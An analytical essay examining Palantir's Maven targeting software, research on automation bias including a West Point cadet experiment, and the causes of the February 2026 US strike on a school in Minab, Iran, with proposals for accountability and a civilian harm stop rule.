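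Karp has asked more of other companies. On 17 September 2026 he told CNBC that developers of advanced AI who warn of its dangers should have to say what they are doing about them, and that "if you're not doing it, you're not being responsible" (Novak, 2026, *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*). He accused companies such as Anthropic of wanting the government to shield them from liability. According to a Chinese report on the interview, *AI安全风险引爆担忧* (黄, 2026), he also argued that irresponsible developers should face civil and criminal liability.

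Karp was talking about AI labs, not weapons software. The cases differ because a military customer controls how it uses Maven and has its own legal duties. But the labs have customers too, and Karp evidently doesn't think this excuses them. He said in 2023 that there are "huge ethical issues on the battlefield". By his own standard, Palantir should be able to say what it does about those issues and which failures it would accept liability for.

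Hudson wants Congress to adopt a "civilian stop rule" for AI-assisted targeting, which wouldn't depend on Palantir volunteering. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the software's role. The rule is similar to the "error budget" that software engineers sometimes use. When a service has failed too often, they stop releasing new features until they have found and fixed the cause.

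The suspension is the most questionable part. If Maven also helps to protect troops from attack, switching it off during a war could lead to deaths, and an enemy might fake evidence of civilian deaths to trigger a suspension. Congress could limit the suspension to planned strikes on fixed sites, where officers usually have time to check targets by other means. The independent review does not carry these risks, and it would give investigators a reason to demand the records that Karp's explain-and-verify principle requires.

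## Automation bias and the Minab school strike

Karp's claim that people stay in control is convincing only if officers check the software's output. Critics doubt that they do, citing automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when contrary evidence is available. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 has become the main test case. Pentagon investigators reportedly listed overreliance on AI among the strike's causes, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

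### Why people defer to software

Suppose an officer opens a recommended target and sees coordinates, an image, a label and a proposed weapon. This is all she needs to order the strike, and she can approve it with a click. If she disagrees, she has to find another source, explain her doubts to a superior and hold up the operation.

Experience will also make her more likely to agree with the software. If 99 of every 100 recommendations are right and a proper check takes 15 minutes, she will spend 25 hours checking for each mistake she finds. That is clearly worth it when the mistaken target is a school, but on most days she will find no mistakes, and she may gradually stop looking. More accurate software can therefore make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people made significantly more of these errors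 with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the software gave no alert. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification and to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

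Telling officers to distrust the software wouldn't solve the problem. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a plane whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, after participants answered, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which could be wrong,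 and they could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested or as still in testing.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. The paper's explanation is that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while people who know more also know its limits.

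However, these figures measure how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice led them to a better one. Participants also switched most often when the advice came from a thoroughly trained human analyst, so people don't defer only to machines.

The later experiment comes closer to measuring automation bias. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to work out the answer.

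| | West Point cadets | Similar civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which people followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate the problem because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The predicted rates in the last row come from a statistical model restricted to wrong advice and are about twice as high. By both measures, the cadets made the error less than half as often.

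The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure isn't reliable evidence that stubbornness is a bigger problem than deference. The 236 cadets should have received AI advice in about 520 easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516, so it evidently includes rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

These results are good news for Karp, since they suggest that trained people can resist bad advice. But there are several reasons to doubt that officers using Maven would do as well as the cadets:

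- The cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey, with no superior waiting for an answer and no lives at stake.
- They committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer using Maven usually sees the software's suggestion first, so she has no earlier judgment of her own to defend.
- The experiment didn't test errors of omission, which may matter more for Minab.

Training may also explain less of the gap than it seems to. The cadets volunteered, they took the test three years after the civilians, and they were much better at identifying planes, although the model adjusted for practice scores. The civilians' 52 percent was barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

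### How long officers had

The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, which would be the time available for each review only if a single team had handled every target in sequence. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers normally check planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the 20 teams spread their reviews over 48 hours, each target would get nearly an hour.

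Figures from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, are more worrying. He told CBS in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That is 14.4 seconds per strike, down from four person-hours if the 50 planners worked ten eight-hour days.

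Planning includes tasks such as matching aircraft to targets, and Sankar's figures don't separate these from checking whether a target is valid. Much of the time cut from planning may have been drudgery. If the Pentagon kept all 50 planners for the full two weeks, they could spend nearly all of that time checking targets, which would be a great improvement, but one planner with four hours can't seriously check anything.

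Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, suggests that the military chose speed in Iran. According to Erfan's (2026) summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an order for an extensive assault came in the final days of February, and staff then used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, a task that had previously taken hours.

### How the school became a target

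The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between the school and the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) showed that the watchtowers near the school had been removed, that the building had three public entrances, and that its walls had been painted blue and pink. By 2018, a football pitch and playground markings were also visible.

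An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

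The Pentagon then removed people who might have caught the mistake. On Hegseth's orders, it cut the staff of its civilian harm units by roughly 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Commanders also had warnings that their information was old. According to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the lists at the start of the war.

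On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school while classes were on. Target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as military. Bloomberg counted at least 123 dead children. The Minab prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to a CNN report published by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The prosecutor's list of pupils has 73 boys and 47 girls, though many accounts describe a girls' school.

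President Trump at first blamed Iran, but by mid-March preliminary findings pointed to an American strike using outdated data, and Hegseth announced an investigation. Officials involved in it later told Bloomberg that the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report, which had been nearly finished for months, would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have released it by early December, so the public still depends on anonymous accounts.

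### Human error or overreliance on AI

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the humans who gather intelligence and build target lists were to blame. The evidence about the 2019 note strongly supports them. The bad record existed long before the war, and it could have misled an officer working with paper maps. In Syria in the mid-2010s, before Maven existed, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. A Revolutionary Guard naval base would also have been an obvious target in any war with Iran.

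Better software might have prevented the strike. A program could compare the database entry with recent satellite images or public listings and flag any conflict for a person to review. Albergotti notes that Iranian business listings included the school, and that a simple internet search might have been enough.

But blaming humans doesn't rule out the software as a contributing cause, because a system's design can encourage automation bias, which is itself a human error. According to Bloomberg, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't. Anyone who skipped a check because of that expectation would have relied too much on AI and made an error of omission, a kind of error the West Point experiment didn't test.

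CNN's account points to a different mistake, since commanders weren't deferring to a machine if they saw a warning and ignored it to save time. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places the alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform, which makes it harder to understand why anyone was still waiting for Maven to flag the problem. Perhaps the alerts were in a separate system and never appeared in Maven. Or senior commanders may have seen them while the staff preparing the strikes did not. Both accounts could then be right about different people, and the staff's misplaced trust in Maven would have removed the last chance to catch the problem after their commanders ignored the warnings.

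How much Maven contributed to this strike is less certain. Marta Bo, a legal researcher relying on press reports from March, wrote in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that the attack didn't necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools and that human error was the key factor. Bloomberg's later account deserves more weight because its sources took part in the internal review, but without the report, outsiders can't tell whether investigators considered AI a major or minor cause.

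Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, however, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. On CBS, Sankar blamed human error and described new checks. He also denied that AI picks the targets, saying, "That's not what's happening." Karp wouldn't discuss particular strikes with CNBC in March, though he may have discussed Minab in another interview.

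Adding a safety feature after an accident weakens the suggestion that finding bad intelligence is simply somebody else's job, though it isn't an admission of fault and companies shouldn't be discouraged from doing it. Bo writes that systems like Maven already include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If Maven had them in February, investigators should ask who configured them and why they didn't help.

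The new checks could also create more automation bias. Suppose officers catch 80 of every 100 outdated records, and the software independently catches 90. Together they would miss only two. If officers came to trust the alerts and stopped checking, ten would be missed, which is still better than the original 20. But if the software caught only 70, 30 would be missed, more than without the software. Palantir and the Pentagon should therefore test officers and software together, instead of the software alone, and deliberately include some outdated records.

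### Whether a human decision settles the matter

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Bloomberg in June that he didn't know exactly how the military had used Claude, but that the company's principle, "a human makes the final decision", had been followed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he couldn't know the principle had been followed without knowing how Claude was used. This is a little unfair, because he could know that Maven requires a person to order each strike without knowing what Claude contributed to the Minab strike.

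If a person did order the strike, Claude was not acting as a fully autonomous weapon, the military use that Anthropic refuses to allow. In that case, somebody also had the authority to refuse and a legal duty to take precautions. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) accuses Amodei of shifting blame to an unnamed human and argues that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, whether or not it used AI.

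His remark doesn't establish whether anyone exercised real judgment. It would be equally true if the person had studied the record carefully, approved the target in seconds because Maven raised no alert, or seen a warning and ignored it. The Pentagon would need to fix different things in each case.
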